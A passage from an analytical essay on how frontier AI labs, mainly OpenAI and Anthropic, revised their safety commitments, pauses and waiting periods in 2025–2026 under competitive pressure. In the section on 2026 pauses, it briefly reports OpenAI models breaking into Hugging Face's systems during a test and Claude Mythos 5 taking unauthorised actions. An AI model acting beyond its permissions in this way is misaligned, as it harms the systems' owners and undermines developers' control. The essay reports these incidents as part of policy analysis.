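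Because of these conditions, the clause does not simply allow OpenAI to match its most careless rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the more basic objection that the new framework, though better organised than the old one, was "not much of a commitment" in substance, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

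The framework is still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it publicly applied the framework, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in its forthcoming Astra model.

Anthropic made a more fundamental change when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Under the first version, from September 2023, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, confirms that the promise covered both development and deployment. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

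Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

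An appendix lists what Anthropic promises in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
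| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

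Close followers weaken the two promises to delay. The first requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which Anthropic could hardly have had in late November, when its best public model was level with OpenAI's. The second, to match careful competitors, requires strong evidence about all of them, which becomes harder to obtain with each new developer near the frontier. If copying helps a secretive developer get that close, Anthropic's written duty to delay could lapse even though its own models are no safer.

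The two companies' clauses have opposite defaults. OpenAI's requirements apply unless a rival's conduct gives it a reason to loosen them. Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. This preserves its discretion but gives outsiders a weaker commitment to hold it to than the 2023 promise did.

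Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in public whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and he replied "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Staff, money and testing time

Labs' safety promises are easier to compare than their safety efforts, because no frontier lab publishes a regular, audited figure for safety spending. For example, Anthropic reportedly spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that figure is not broken down into safety and capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining risks, but he gives no number.

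According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models to projects such as alignment, which is the work of making a model's behaviour fit human intentions. Outsiders can't calculate what share of staff now works on safety, because they don't know how many people did so before or how many stayed on capabilities. They also can't tell how long the transfers will last.

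The evidence on testing time is mostly second-hand. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for checks that had taken months with GPT-4. The Decoder linked such reports to the revised framework, which relies more on automated tests backed by deeper reviews. Automation could explain some of the time saved, since machines can repeat standard tests quickly, but it is less likely to replace people looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

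In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full safety assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. It had also finished its latest round of assessments three days late. The same revision removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less dangerous models, so Anthropic then treated copying as a safety problem only for models capable of serious harm.

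In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal the weights. Anthropic argued that too few employees could do this to affect the risk much. The change may have been a response to pressure to release, or Anthropic may have been checking its rules just before it had to apply them.

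Even with better accounting, labs could report very different amounts of safety spending for similar work, because much safety work also improves the product or protects a lab's lead. Comparing their spending over time would require common definitions and at least several years of figures, and neither exists.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

The two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, both paused training in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following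 rogue agent hacks*).

On 30 November Amodei announced another delay, this time without a preceding incident. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. None of the promises in its policy's appendix clearly required this, so Anthropic appears to have gone beyond its written commitments.

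Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining very substantial in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead if all other work at Anthropic also stopped, but research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they suspect their model slightly underestimates the postponement.

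Postponing a training run may mean that Anthropic's customers get the next model six weeks later, which could reduce sales. But dangerous capabilities depend on the whole research programme, and researchers who keep working during the delay can start the run with better methods. The delay may therefore be a real commercial sacrifice while postponing dangerous capabilities very little.

Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a rule slows the loop in which each model helps build the next, and the delays add up.

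Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model and find that the same waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The wait binds no other lab, and Anthropic calls it an experiment and a first small step.

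### The accord and the proposed limits

The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan's racing model therefore predicts no slowdown, although the audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work.

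Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly criticizes the evaluators inside the labs, who have no government penalties to back them up. A lab that fails a voluntary audit risks embarrassment and perhaps some customers. That may be enough to make it fix a mistake that is easy to correct, but is less likely to make it give up its lead.

The accord also has no Chinese signatories. It can reassure American labs about each other, but it does nothing to slow Chinese followers that can progress without copying American labs.

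According to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

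A common measure would let labs see how close their rivals were to a limit without revealing the rivals' methods. But the labs would first have to replace their own test data with a shared, secret collection of text and agree to report on unreleased models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A lab could stay under the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more useful without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

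Neither the accord nor OpenAI's proposal gives a lab a strong reason to hold back when a rival does not. But both show that the largest labs want rules that also bind their rivals, as the racing models predict.

### Whether the market rewards safety

Amodei believes that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that other companies then became much more interested in that practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial pressure can also produce a race to the bottom.

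The argument about recruitment is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them are worried. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes an open letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. Still, a lab that ignored so many of its own staff could lose some of them to a rival.

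However, the evidence for Amodei's account is mainly his own experience. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic. He also doubts that the industry's best practices are good enough, and notes that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by competing for the lead. Recruits also give Anthropic more capacity to build powerful models, whatever their reason for joining.

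Customers have a direct reason to want models that don't leak their data or damage their systems, but much less of one to pay for preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic, which advertises its caution more than most labs, earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, so a reputation for safety is compatible with commercial success. However, Anthropic's strength in programming tools could explain most of its sales.

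Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85 after it announced the November delay, according to Reuters figures relayed by Parekh. They had dipped below their offering price of $83 the week before. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also links the rise to the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, since other news could have moved the price, but it counts against the idea that shareholders automatically oppose any delay.

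Courts could also make carelessness expensive. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with safety legislation. He and Mowshowitz both consider liability useful but insufficient.

### Policy changes and catch-up dates

If close followers make labs weaken their commitments, labs should tend to weaken them soon after followers catch up. The dates only partly fit this prediction.

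| Date | Change | Latest major catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safety falls behind | None comparable |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | DeepSeek-R1, 85 days earlier |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise | DeepSeek-R1, 400 days earlier |
| 12 September 2026 | Heads of four leading labs support a slower pace | Kimi K3, 58 days earlier |
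| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces its six-week delay | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 38 days earlier |

OpenAI's clause is the best match. Anyone could run R1 without DeepSeek's external filters, which is close to the situation the clause describes. But on the day R1 came out, President Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety, so OpenAI could also have been responding to weaker regulation, or to its American rivals.

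Copying explains Anthropic's revision less well. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models were further behind in early 2026 than when R1 came out. Anthropic knew that rivals were copying its models, since it published its first accusations of large-scale distillation the day before the new policy. But the policy cites other developers' conduct in general, not copying, as the reason for the change.

Anthropic's own progress may better explain why it reconsidered its promise to pause. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have brought further obligations. A promise to pause is easy to keep while dangerous models are years away and much harder to keep when the next model may be dangerous. Anthropic would therefore probably have reconsidered the promise at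 about this time even if followers had made no progress, although nearby rivals made it harder to keep.

Anthropic's finances could have discouraged a pause or made one easier. Its sales were growing quickly in early 2026, which made a pause more expensive. But by the end of November it had raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could more easily afford to wait.

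Contrary to the prediction, the labs became more willing to slow down after Kimi K3, even though followers were closer than they had been for most of the previous year. Amodei attributes his change of mind partly to the much faster progress of AI since the summer, and the July incidents gave every lab another reason for caution. In June, the US government had also restricted Anthropic's best models and then OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Labs that expected more intervention had a reason to propose their own rules.

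But none of this restored the promise that Anthropic had dropped. The company delayed one training run by choice and is not bound to delay another. Five dated changes, most of them involving one company, are also far too few to separate the effect of followers from other causes.

When labs explain their decisions, they emphasize their peers more than copiers. Amodei estimates that US labs are a few months apart and that Chinese models are usually no more than six to twelve months behind. If he is right, a lab considering a delay has more to fear from another American lab than from a Chinese follower.
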